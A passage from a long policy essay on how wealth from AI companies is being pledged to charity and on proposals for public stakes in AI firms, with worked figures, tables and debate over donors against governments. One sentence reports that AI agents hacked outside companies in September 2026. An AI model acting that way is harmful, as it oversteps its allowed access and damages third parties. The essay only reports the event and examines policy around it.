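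Galle had already made this complaint about American foundations in general. Before the restructuring, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities, argued that OpenAI's charitable assets belonged with a nonprofit independent of the company. An independent board might sell shares faster, since it would have no reason to care how the sales affected OpenAI's share price or next funding round.

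The foundation responds that it has only just begun. Taylor described the $1 billion as the start of a quick expansion, and in March the foundation was still hiring its senior staff and had no executive director. A new team that tried to give away $11 billion in a year would probably waste much of it. Shares in a private company are also harder to sell than publicly traded shares.

Waiting has also been profitable so far. If the foundation had sold 5% of its stake in October 2025, it would have raised $6.5 billion. By May the same shares were worth $11 billion. A patient donor would count that as a success, but the gain depended on one company, and a careful trustee would not normally keep nearly everything in a single stock.

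The foundation's argument is stronger than its critics' for its first year or two, but it weakens after that, particularly given what OpenAI believes about AI. If AI is about to disrupt work and create new dangers, money for retraining or biosecurity will do more good before the disruption than ten years after it. The foundation could answer much of the criticism by publishing a spending schedule. Spending the $25 billion over ten years, for example, would average $2.5 billion a year, just over 1% of the stake.

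### Elon Musk's foundation and the SpaceX shares

Musk now owns a rival to OpenAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. His record as a donor shows that even a legal minimum may not achieve much. The Musk Foundation is a private foundation, subject to the 5% rule. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the foundation had fallen short three years in a row, including by $421 million in 2023. A foundation can legally make up a shortfall in the following year before the 30% tax applies.

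Much of the money has gone to organisations close to Musk, including a Texas nonprofit, run by his associates, that set up a school there. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the foundation had $16 billion, that Musk spent about an hour a week on it, and that most of its giving in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. Such grants can do good, since children attend the school, but they offer little support for the pluralism argument because the money passes from one body under a donor's influence to another.

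Musk's newest promise is to give a SpaceX share to every child in the United States. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, values the gift at $10 billion. The country has about 73 million children, so each would get around $137, regardless of family wealth. As with Alaska's dividend, families would decide how to use the money, although Musk has chosen both the asset and the recipients.

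The gift could also help SpaceX. Tens of millions of families with a SpaceX share might feel protective of the company when Congress considers taxing or regulating it, as Governor Hammond hoped Alaskans would feel about their oil fund. The feeling would probably be mild, because the gift amounts to only $137 a child.

### How much giving this adds up to

Nan Ransohoff, who runs the public goods team at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of how much charities could receive each year from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. She published it in May 2026, before the Public Benefit Fund existed. The Associated Press gives her result as at least $37 billion a year, and the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion. The essay *philanthropy needs ambitious projects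 immediately* gives a figure of about $50 billion, or 8% of what Americans now give.

The estimate depends on what the companies will be worth, what share of their stock will go to charity, and how much of that money donors will spend each year. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* uses round numbers of $400 billion in assets and 10% annual spending, or $40 billion a year. The later figures for Anthropic give almost the same asset total. The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion, the founders' $112 billion and the employees' $66 billion, including the match, add up to $398 billion at the offer price. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption changes.

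| Assumption | Assets | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Donors spend 10% a year | $398 billion | $40 billion |
| Donors spend 5% a year | $398 billion | $20 billion |
| The OpenAI Foundation spends $1 billion a year, the others 10% | $398 billion | $19 billion |
| Anthropic's founders withdraw their pledge | $286 billion | $29 billion |
| Anthropic's shares trade at $120 | $478 billion | $48 billion |
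| The Public Benefit Fund also spends 10% | $468 billion | $47 billion |

The spending rate is the shakiest assumption. A rate of 10% would mean $22 billion a year from the OpenAI Foundation, 22 times the minimum it has planned. Asterisk calls 10% reasonable because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones did, but warns that possible outcomes vary much more than a single number suggests. In *always be closing*, McIntire argues that nobody can know the valuations or the shares that donors will set aside, and that such large numbers mainly create a sense of urgency, as a car salesman does.

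McIntire is right that the $37 billion estimate isn't a forecast, but it is based on real holdings, since the OpenAI Foundation owns its shares and Anthropic has already transferred stock to its fund. The estimate is most useful as a rough upper limit on giving over the next few years, when lock-ups, small staffs and cautious boards will probably keep the actual amount well below it.

The last table compares the promises, with Anthropic's shares at $83 and OpenAI's at their May valuation.

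| | Amount | Legal force | Who decides | Start of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The fund holds the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | Anthropic's board, unless new rules say otherwise | No date set |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $66 billion | A written company plan sets the match | Mainly the employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | None: voluntary and revocable | Each founder | Some shares free around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
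| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion, with $25 billion committed to two causes | A charity owns the shares and must use them for its mission, with no minimum payout | The foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's | Began in December 2025 |
| Musk's SpaceX shares for children | $10 billion | A public promise | Musk chooses the recipients, and families use the shares | Unclear |

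## Proposals to put AI wealth under public control

Some of the shares that AI founders and companies have promised to charity could go to the public instead. In 2026 a senator, the president and OpenAI each suggested giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Californians voted on taxing billionaires' wealth. By early December the federal government had not announced a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

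| | What would change hands | Size | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company | $7 trillion, by his office's estimate | A commission votes the shares, and Congress allocates the income | Introduced in June, not passed |
| Trump's proposed stakes | Unspecified shares in AI companies | Not stated | Not settled | No stake in a leading AI developer |
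| Sam Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading AI company | About $118 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic | Not settled | Early talks reported in July |
| Proposition 40 | 5% of most of the wealth of California's billionaires, once | $100 billion, by its backers' estimate | The state legislature, mainly for health care | Rejected in November |
| Gifts to Trump accounts | Cash or listed shares | $6.25 billion from one couple | Donors choose groups of children, whose families later spend the money | Open since July |

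The $118 billion is 5% of OpenAI at its May valuation of roughly $850 billion plus 5% of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require each large AI company to give the Treasury enough new shares to own half the company. A company with 10 billion shares, for example, would issue another 10 billion. The company would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

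The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment, the largest models or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from the senator's office, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current valuations. A fund that size implies companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would make up only about a sixth of that, so most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, cloud computing companies and other businesses.

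A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose four members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, but a party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress would control every stage of the selection. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been weakening this kind of protection.

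With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. It could usually pass decisions as well, because some private shareholders never vote. It would also appoint representatives to each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue those directors for putting these goals ahead of profit. The transfer covers every class of share, which would make it harder for founders to keep control through special voting stock like Anthropic's.

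Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value, less running costs. That is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as possible uses, and spending on those would leave less for cheques. Congress would have to approve the spending every year, so the payment would not be guaranteed.

The bigger difficulty is raising cash. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares, and many AI companies reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor in *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* that he expected no normal dividends for a very long time. The commission could choose to sell shares, but raising $350 billion would mean selling over four times as much stock each year as Anthropic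 sold in its record offering. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% after ten years, reducing its voting power.

Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, the companies and not the government would bear the losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but a Congress that relied on the fund to pay for health care would still face a budget gap.

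The bill would also tax new investment, because a company would have to match every later share issue with an equal number of free shares for the Treasury. Suppose a company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The matching shares would move roughly $5 billion of value from its existing private shareholders to the fund. AI companies raise money often, so this could slow their growth considerably. (Someone who wants AI development to slow down may count that as an advantage.)

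The Center Square, a news service, quoted one policy analyst who called the bill "nutty" and others who expected AI companies to move abroad. The bill would partly prevent this by taxing a company that moved its legal home but was still run from the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders. It could do little about start-ups founded abroad.

The bill would also halve the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion stake and the value of the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity. It would therefore move well over $200 billion from private boards and donors to a fund that Congress controls.

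Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republican control. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. If a later Congress passed a similar bill, AI companies would almost certainly challenge it in court, probably as an uncompensated taking of property or an unconstitutional wealth tax.

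### Trump's statements and the Intel stake

Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He did not say how large the stakes would be or whether the government would pay for them. Vice-President JD Vance later said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the returns arrive.

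Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reported in June that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to put them into the government's new investment accounts for children. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 the administration had dropped a plan for such a fund because of concerns about the national debt. Some Republican senators doubted the idea of AI stakes, which Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called a "head-scratcher".

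The administration has been much quicker to take stakes in other industries. By December 1 the government held shares in 41 companies, including small mining firms and the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel in return for grants that Congress had intended as subsidies, with no shares required. Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) cites board papers in which a government lawyer warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's finance chief was also told that "rejection will have consequences".

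The Intel agreement gave the government no board seat and required it to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its shares therefore gave it little formal say, though it had plenty of influence by other means. Trump has since talked about taking a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and officials told reporters to take him seriously. AI developers have no comparable grants for the government to convert, so it would have to buy shares at high prices, persuade companies to donate them, or get a tax through Congress. It could also pressure companies in other ways. In June, while officials were discussing stakes, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

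### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, even those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. It would hold a mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify where the initial money would come from. It also suggested relying more on taxes on capital, because AI might shrink the wages that are now taxed to fund much of the welfare system.

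Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had talked with the White House for over a year about donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to the US government. Altman also floated the idea that every leading AI company should give 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

At late-2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together contribute about a sixtieth of the amount Sanders wants. If the fund held only their contributions and paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $14 annually. Including more companies would raise that figure, but Microsoft and Meta executives had already reacted coldly to the idea of government stakes. Anthropic was more open to public funds in principle, and the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the company's proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes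 in AI".

Part of OpenAI's gift would also come from a charity. If every shareholder contributed in proportion to its stake, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26%, would give up around $11 billion of a $42.5 billion gift. Control of that money would move from the foundation's private board to the government. Investors would pay the rest, for a public purpose they might not have chosen.

### Owner and regulator at once

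The main objection to public ownership is that a government might regulate companies less strictly if it profits from them. Suppose a safety regulator is considering whether to delay new AI models, and the delay would cut the companies' share prices by 10%. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American would lose about $100 a year. If the government instead held 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, each person would lose about $1.40 a year. Stakes that small would give a regulator little reason to be lenient, but citizens would also gain little from them. A stake large enough to provide a noticeable income would give voters a reason to oppose the delay.

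American states have been in a similar position since tobacco companies began paying them under the 1998 settlement. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its settlement payments, and more than 30 state attorneys general supported its request for a smaller bond. Many of the same states were raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking at work in those years, so their interest in the payments did not stop them from regulating.

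Public ownership could also make a bailout more likely. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still vote to use other money. It might find a bailout hard to refuse if 340 million people stood to lose a yearly payment.

A government could use its shares to reward friends and punish critics. The Intel papers suggest that this administration already mixes ownership with threats. CBS News reported that Trump owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while pushing for the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which raised the share price. An independent commission would offer some protection. Sanders's bill would make commissioners publish their votes and bar them, but not the president, from holding AI shares.

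Supporters of public stakes say that owning shares would give citizens both an income and a say in how companies are run. A regulator can already order a company to stop selling a dangerous product, but a director representing the public would hear about plans earlier and could question decisions that no law covers, such as how many workers to replace with AI. This influence requires votes, which the income does not, and a donated 5% stake would carry very few unless other shareholders joined in. Norway's oil fund avoids much of the conflict between owning companies and regulating them by investing only abroad, mostly in companies that Norway doesn't regulate. An American fund could gradually swap its AI shares for a broad mixture of others, but would then give up the control that Sanders wants.

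### Taxes instead of shares

Ordinary taxes can raise similar sums without making the government a shareholder. The federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profit. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in taxable profit and pays $21 billion in tax. If it paid out the rest as dividends, a 5% stake would bring the government another $3.95 billion. Raising the tax rate to 26% would instead bring in another $5 billion, even if the company paid no dividends, and nobody would have to value the shares or decide how to vote them.

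The government already has a larger financial interest in AI profits through the corporate tax than a 5% stake would give it, which also weakens the conflict-of-interest argument against small stakes. But the tax applies to all profitable companies, so it gives officials less reason to favour a particular one.

The case for taking shares is that founders may become rich long before their companies report much profit. A fast-growing company can reinvest heavily and report little taxable profit while its share price rises sharply, and founders who don't sell their shares pay no capital gains tax. Sanders told the Senate that he wanted to tax "something that is far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Congress could tax some of this wealth in other ways, such as taxing gains at death, but it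 would wait decades for much of the money.

The economist Dean Baker has long proposed a compromise in which companies give the government non-voting shares instead of paying corporate tax. The government would receive the same dividends per share as other shareholders, and the same price if the company bought back its stock, so it would be difficult to hide profits from the government without also hiding them from the other shareholders. Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the boardroom, though the government would still gain from a higher share price.

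Government-held shares would probably capture more of the AI windfall over the next few years than a profits tax. The tax seems better for steadily funding public services, because it would collect money from whichever companies eventually profit from AI. Congress could later lower the tax rate or sell the shares.

### Why a company might offer shares

A company that gives the government a stake might hope for contracts, lighter rules or a rescue. It might also hope that a small gift would head off a larger demand. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI's early talks took place as political pressure was rising. The article appeared two weeks after Sanders introduced a bill for a 50% stake.

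Sanders's bill can't have prompted the idea, however, since OpenAI had raised it with the administration the year before. Altman's wish to include every leading company also counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, because OpenAI would gain no favour over rivals that gave the same amount. But the companies could still benefit together, since a government with shares in all of them might be slower to break them up or to help a newcomer that threatened their profits.

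OpenAI may sincerely want to share its wealth and also gain protection. Its motives matter less than the terms of the gift. Shares held by a fund with independent managers, published rules and no power over regulators would give the company less protection than shares the White House controlled directly. One AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that had spoken well of the idea would make no real effort to carry it out.

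### California's vote on billionaires

California's Proposition 40 would have taxed most of the wealth of people worth over $1 billion at 5%, mainly to pay for health care. It would have applied to anyone living in the state at the start of 2026, even if they left later. Brian Galle, the legal scholar who objects to foundations that spend slowly, helped design the tax, and a health workers' union sponsored it. Its backers promised it would raise $100 billion, but economists at Stanford's Hoover Institution expected about $40 billion, partly because several of the richest residents had moved away before the deadline.

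The tax would have taken much less from AI founders than they have pledged to give away. Anthropic's seven founders hold shares worth about $140 billion at the offer price. If all seven lived in California, they would have owed about $7 billion on those shares. They have pledged to give away $112 billion, though they can withdraw that pledge, while the tax would have been compulsory.

Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%. Its opponents spent $378 million, or 38 cents for every $100 that backers hoped the tax would raise, so the campaign was cheap for anyone who expected to owe it. The spending may have changed the result, since a swing of three points would have been enough. But Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, also opposed the tax, and voters had reason to worry about losing revenue. California depends on a few rich people for much of its income tax, and the state's budget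 analysts warned that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more every year if some of them left.

Californians also passed Proposition 42, which makes a tax like this much harder to enact. The state legislature normally can't repeal a voter-approved measure without another public vote, so supporters of a new tax would probably have to overcome that obstacle first. Proposition 42 doesn't limit Congress, which could still pass a national wealth tax or a bill like Sanders's.

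The vote on Proposition 40 is good evidence that this tax couldn't win a majority in a liberal state after an expensive campaign, but weaker evidence about taxing the rich in general. Californians approved higher income tax rates for top earners in 2012 and 2016, then in 2022 rejected an extra tax on incomes above $2 million that would have paid mostly for electric cars and charging stations. They seem to judge each tax by its design and purpose.

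The result is even weaker evidence of who voters think should allocate AI wealth. Someone could have voted no because she trusted billionaires to give the money away, expected them to leave, or wanted Congress to tax them instead. In Verasight's national poll, most people supported taking half of AI companies' stock, but respondents had not just seen months of advertising against it. A federal proposal would face a similar campaign, so 47% may be a better guide than the poll to how it would do in a real vote.

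### Private gifts in government-run accounts

Trump accounts, which Congress created in 2025, combine public and private money. The government pays $1,000 into an account for each American baby born from 2025 to 2028. Older children can have accounts, but without the federal payment. Families, employers and donors can add money. The law requires the money to be invested in low-cost funds that track American share indexes, and children generally can't withdraw anything until the year they turn 18.

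Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan promised $6.25 billion, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). The gift provides $250 each for 25 million children aged ten or under in areas where the typical household earns less than $150,000. Fortune's *Trump accounts for kids get funding boost from Dalio and BlackRock* (2025) reported that the investor Ray Dalio promised $250 each for roughly 300,000 children in Connecticut. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, counts at least 94 companies, foundations, individuals and states that have announced contributions or help with opening accounts.

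Donors and the government share the decisions. Congress wrote the rules on who can have an account and how the money is invested. A charitable donor can choose children by state, local area or year of birth but can't pick individual children, and the family or the grown child eventually decides what to buy. This gives donors much less control than a foundation would and avoids much of the paternalism that critics dislike. It also divides the money among many children, so each gets only a small amount. A ten-year-old who received $250 would have about $370 at 18 if the money grew by 5% a year after inflation.

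AI shares could make the accounts much larger. Jacob Bogage of Reuters reported in July that donors could now give listed shares to the accounts through the Treasury. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5%, as Altman suggested, and the money went into accounts, as Bessent wanted, each of the country's 73 million children could receive about $1,600. Equal payments would give poor children the largest gain relative to what they already have, but richer families can add thousands of dollars every year, so the gap between accounts could still widen.

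Gifts to the accounts raise a milder version of the worry about buying favour. Fortune described business leaders as eager to show support for a programme that Trump sees as part of his legacy. The Dells' $250 goes to the child whatever Trump thinks of them, but it may also earn them his goodwill. The federal $1,000 ends with babies born in 2028, and steady private giving might make it easier for Congress to let it lapse, unless families who already have accounts demand the $1,000 for their next child.

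## Whether AI company leaders would choose better than governments

One argument for putting AI wealth under public control is that a government would use it better than its owners. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, doubts that taxing people like him achieves much. He told CNBC that doubling his taxes was "not going to help that teacher in Queens", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. He also said the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax.

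Bezos's arithmetic is right, but it covers only his own tax bill. ProPublica, working from leaked tax records, found that he paid $973 million in federal income tax from 2014 to 2018, or about $195 million a year. Doubling that would pay for roughly 15 more minutes of federal spending a year, though if New York City's 75,000 or so public school teachers shared the money, each would get $2,600. A tax would also apply to everyone as rich as Bezos, so his bill alone is a poor guide to what it could raise. His own proposal would cost the Treasury more than $60 billion a year, over 300 times what doubling his tax would raise, and somebody would have to cover that. His remark is a reasonable argument for saying what a new tax will pay for, but a weak argument for letting him decide how the money is spent.

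### Knowledge and speed

AI leaders can claim to have foreseen how much the technology would matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that people like him expected AI to reshape every area of policy within a few years, while most policymakers saw something closer to a new consumer app. A donor who spots a danger early can pay for defences before any legislature is convinced the danger is real.

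AI company leaders may understand what AI might do without knowing what would help a clerk who loses her job to it. Zuckerberg understood software but had never visited a school in Newark. Donors can hire people with the right knowledge, as the OpenAI Foundation has done for its health programme, but so can governments. The leaders' forecasts may also be wrong. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so it may be 2030 before anyone knows whether he was right. The leaders' expertise is most valuable in AI safety, but that is also the field where they have the most to gain or lose from the research findings.

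Amodei also complains that Congress is slow. He compares it to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and thinks AI could go from a toy to a superhuman workforce in the time it takes to pass a law. He concedes that slowness is often wise, because governments have dangerous powers. Congress can also act quickly. In March 2020 it passed a $2 trillion pandemic relief law in about two weeks, and the first payments reached people's bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed it.

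Donors moved faster than Congress in 2025, when they rescued some cancelled aid programmes within weeks. AI donors have mostly been slower. Anthropic's fund has no date for its first payment, and the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend less than 0.5% of its stake in a year. In an Asterisk debate in July 2026, Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year.

### People who have no vote

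Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argued against Reich in that debate. Berger pointed out that the people who most need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and are too poor to interest drug companies. He made a similar point about farm animals, and about people who would move to a city if it built more homes. Elections and markets would neglect all of them even if both worked perfectly.

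Reich called humanitarian aid a worthy Band-Aid and said lasting solutions need a capable government in the country receiving it. He is right about health systems, but a new vaccine can save children under a fairly weak government, as long as someone employs nurses to give it. The people Berger wants to help can't vote him out either, which is a more awkward problem for him.

The American government has a mixed record of helping people without a vote. Its HIV programme, PEPFAR, did more for them than almost any donor has, but the cuts of 2025 showed how quickly a president can interrupt such work. Berger put the cuts to all foreign aid at about $40 billion a year, roughly what AI donors might eventually give, so in theory they could replace the lost funding. So far, though, their announced gifts go largely to Americans, including the OpenAI Foundation's first 208 community grants and Musk's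 shares for children. Berger's argument justifies leaving money with donors only if they send much of it to the people he describes.

Efforts to help people in the distant future are harder to assess, because nobody alive today can check the results. Reich thinks planning for events 300 years away is mostly guesswork.

Governments also favour groups with political influence, as New Jersey's legislature arguably did when it gave opioid money to large hospital systems. But donors have political preferences too. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cites reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that Gates would give the money to left-wing nonprofits. Donors also change their minds. The Gates Foundation stopped funding small high schools after eight years, when the ones in New York were succeeding,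 while PEPFAR ran for 22 years before the cuts.

### Putting numbers on lives

Many AI donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where evidence and argument suggest it does the most good. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. The movement's charity evaluators estimate what each programme achieves per dollar, which few legislatures do when they write a budget.

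These estimates need moral judgements as well as data. In 2010 Amodei wrote on GiveWell's blog that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Suppose $100,000 could save 20 infants or 11 adults. If every life counts equally, saving the infants is better. If an adult's death is 2.5 times as bad as an infant's, the same data favour saving the adults, because 11 adults count as much as 27.5 infants. Someone who counts the years of life ahead could reasonably give infants the higher weight, and a parent might reject both formulas.

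Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, cited Amodei's comment in October 2026 as one of the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's giving, according to Olson. But any health ministry that chooses between a children's ward and a heart clinic makes a similar judgement, usually without publishing a number. A published weight gives critics a specific number to dispute but no way to change it.

Reich argues that a donor who insists on quick, measurable results will avoid the risky, long-term projects that best justify having foundations. Coefficient Giving already avoids this problem in much of its work through what Berger calls "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of grants produce nearly all the value. But this approach makes the donor harder to judge. If each grant has a 1% chance of being a hit, a funder with excellent judgement who makes 100 grants still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰)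 of no hits at all. Outsiders could watch for years without learning whether the funder is unlucky or bad at choosing.

Berger still defends measurement where it is possible, as with mosquito nets, because many philanthropists never find out that their projects are failing. But many AI donors may not use these methods, and he expected them to defer to groups like his for well under half of the money.

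### The quarrel over effective altruism

In September 2026, several AI leaders, including Amodei and Altman, called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruism. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

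*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo by a Trump political adviser also circulated in the White House, accusing the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Apart from the shrimp, which refer to the movement's concern for animals, the memo objects to much of what Berger praises. He thinks donors are useful because they help those whom voters neglect, while the memo treats that neglect as a government's proper loyalty to its own people, and evidence about results can't settle that disagreement.

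The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of the movement. He says he isn't a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. But Anthropic does have links to the movement. Daniela's husband once led Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and *Time* found deep ties among the company's early staff and funders. OpenAI has links too, since Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017.

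Some of the movement's critics are Democrats. One donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Other people defend the movement's concerns or suspect the officials' motives. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics of the campaign see it as a distraction from public worry about AI. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. On that question the movement is closer to the public than the White House is, though few voters probably share its interest in shrimp welfare.

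The quarrel reflects poorly on how the government makes choices. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that colleagues had advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Trump had dinner days after the memo appeared. A public fund under the president's direct control could change its priorities just as abruptly.

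### Paying for what they sell

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies objects that AI companies shouldn't define their own charitable duties. "The fox can’t guard the henhouse," she said (Gamboa, 2026). *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, the article that quotes her, describes Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that trains 1,000 fellows to use Anthropic's Claude and places them in charities for a year. At least 400 host organisations each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude. With 400 hosts, the cash grants total $4 million, less than 3% of the programme's cost. The programme mainly helps charities use the donor's product, even if they need something else more, such as a new van.

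The help may still be valuable. Charities apply for it voluntarily, and Anthropic has promised to review the programme after a year. Anthropic also says it keeps work with commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, inside the company rather than in its Public Benefit Fund. The distinction is sensible, but the company decides which projects fall on each side.

Spending on policy raises the same problem with higher stakes. Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who says AI money will have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has funded a political group that fights state AI safety laws, while Anthropic has funded one that wants more safeguards. At most one of these groups can be backing the best policy for the public.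 The Rockefeller Foundation raised similar suspicions when the man it hired to study industrial relations also advised the Rockefeller family on the strike it faced in Colorado.

A founder who plans to give everything away still has a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety law would cut Anthropic's share price by 10% from $120. The shares its founders have pledged would lose about $16 billion in value, leaving that much less for the charities they hope to support. Even a completely unselfish founder could oppose the law to keep more money for malaria patients.

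### Many donors with similar views

The pluralism argument depends on donors thinking differently from one another, and critics say AI donors don't. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, 70% leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were men and the average age was 32. Anthropic's employees may differ from that group, and people with the same politics can support very different causes. But shared beliefs have misled donors before. The Rockefeller family, the Ford Foundation and the Population Council all treated population growth as an emergency, so having several funders did little to correct the mistake.

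The money is also concentrated among a few donors. A common measure of concentration squares each donor's share of the total, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the result, so ten equal donors score 10. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees hold or have pledged about $398 billion at the offer price. If each founder and employee chose independently, the score would be about 3.2, because the OpenAI Foundation has 55% of the money. If the thousands of donors at Anthropic all made the same choices, the score would be 2, the same as for two equal donors.

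Legislators can fall for a fashionable idea too, as many did with eugenics, but they at least have rivals who want their seats and benefit from exposing their mistakes.

### Power and share prices

Reich's complaint about power applies especially to people who run AI companies. He described Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign curriculum while exercising, liking it and launching an American pilot. Reich has ideas about schools too, but nobody has to listen to them. Berger finds this view almost "imperial", as though every private act needed public permission. He sees a large gift as a bigger version of a small one, an expression of what the giver thinks is good. That seems right for a $500 donation, but a gift like Gates's can change other people's schools.

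The public can't vote out the leaders of an AI company either. The pledge by Anthropic's founders covers only their wealth, and they can keep their control even if they give away most of their shares. Amodei has admitted that he is uncomfortable with this kind of power, which he said had concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists AI companies among the possible sources of tyranny, doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control them, and says people at the forefront of AI should "give away both their wealth and their power".

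That wealth is also unstable. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) records that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. The drop reduced the value of the founders' pledged shares by about $19 billion, roughly twice what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, his charitable fund collapsed with it, and charities lost money they had been counting on. Bankman-Fried, once effective altruism's best-known donor, later went to prison for fraud. AI donors can reduce the risk by selling shares gradually and buying a mix of other investments. Governments that rely on capital gains taxes or stock market funds have the same problem, but they can also raise money from other taxes.

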